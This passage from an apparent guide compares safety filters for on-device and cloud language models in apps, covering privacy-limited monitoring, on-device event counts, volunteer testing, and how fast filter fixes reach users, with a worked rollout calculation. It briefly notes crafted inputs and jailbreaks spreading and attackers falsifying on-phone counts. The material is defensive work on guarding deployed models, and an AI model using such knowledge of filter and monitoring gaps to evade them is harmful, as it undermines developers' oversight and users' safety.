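With a cloud model, the developer's server can record which replies the filter blocked and, if the privacy policy permits, keep some conversations for review. With an on-device model, the developer may have no records to review. AICore, for example, does not store requests or replies. If a crafted input starts spreading among the app's users, the developer may first learn about it from news reports.

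Collecting every conversation would solve this problem but sacrifice users' privacy. A compromise is to count events on the phone and, if the user agrees, send only the totals. The home-security app could report that its filter blocked three replies about burglary this week, without sending their text. A sudden rise after a system update would give the team a reason to investigate. But the counts can't include replies that the filter missed, and an attacker who controls the phone can falsify the totals.

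The team therefore has to rely more on its own testing. It can keep phones of different models and system versions and run the fixed tests on each. It can also invite volunteers to use a test version that shares their conversations. Volunteers who know their messages may be read probably won't type what an attacker would, so they are more useful for finding accidents and false alarms than jailbreaks.

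### How quickly a correction reaches users

A developer can change a filter on a server once, and every user gets the new version with their next message. The developer can reverse a bad change just as fast. A sensible precaution is to apply a new rule to a small share of traffic first, unless the failure it fixes is severe enough to justify some extra false alarms.

A filter inside the app takes longer to correct than one on a server, because the developer has to release an update and users have to install it. Suppose 100,000 phones have a faulty filter, and half of the remaining faulty phones install the correction at the end of each week. After four weeks, 6,250 phones would still have the faulty filter. Over the whole rollout, phones would spend a total of 200,000 phone-weeks with the fault. A server correction that took one day would reduce this to about 14,000 phone-weeks, one-fourteenth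 as many.

Developers can't correct a fault in a platform filter themselves. Apple, for example, hardened its filters in iOS 26.4, a system update that users had to install. Until such an update arrives, developers can add their own check or restrict what input the feature accepts.

Developers can shorten the delay by keeping thresholds, blocked addresses and the small guard model in a file that the app downloads separately. The app should verify the file's digital signature so that nobody can substitute a weaker filter during the download. The app can also check for an instruction to switch off a dangerous feature. A phone that stays offline will receive neither the file nor the instruction, and some old phones will never receive the system update. On those phones, the app can limit the feature to fixed prompts, or disable it once the filter file is more than a few weeks old.
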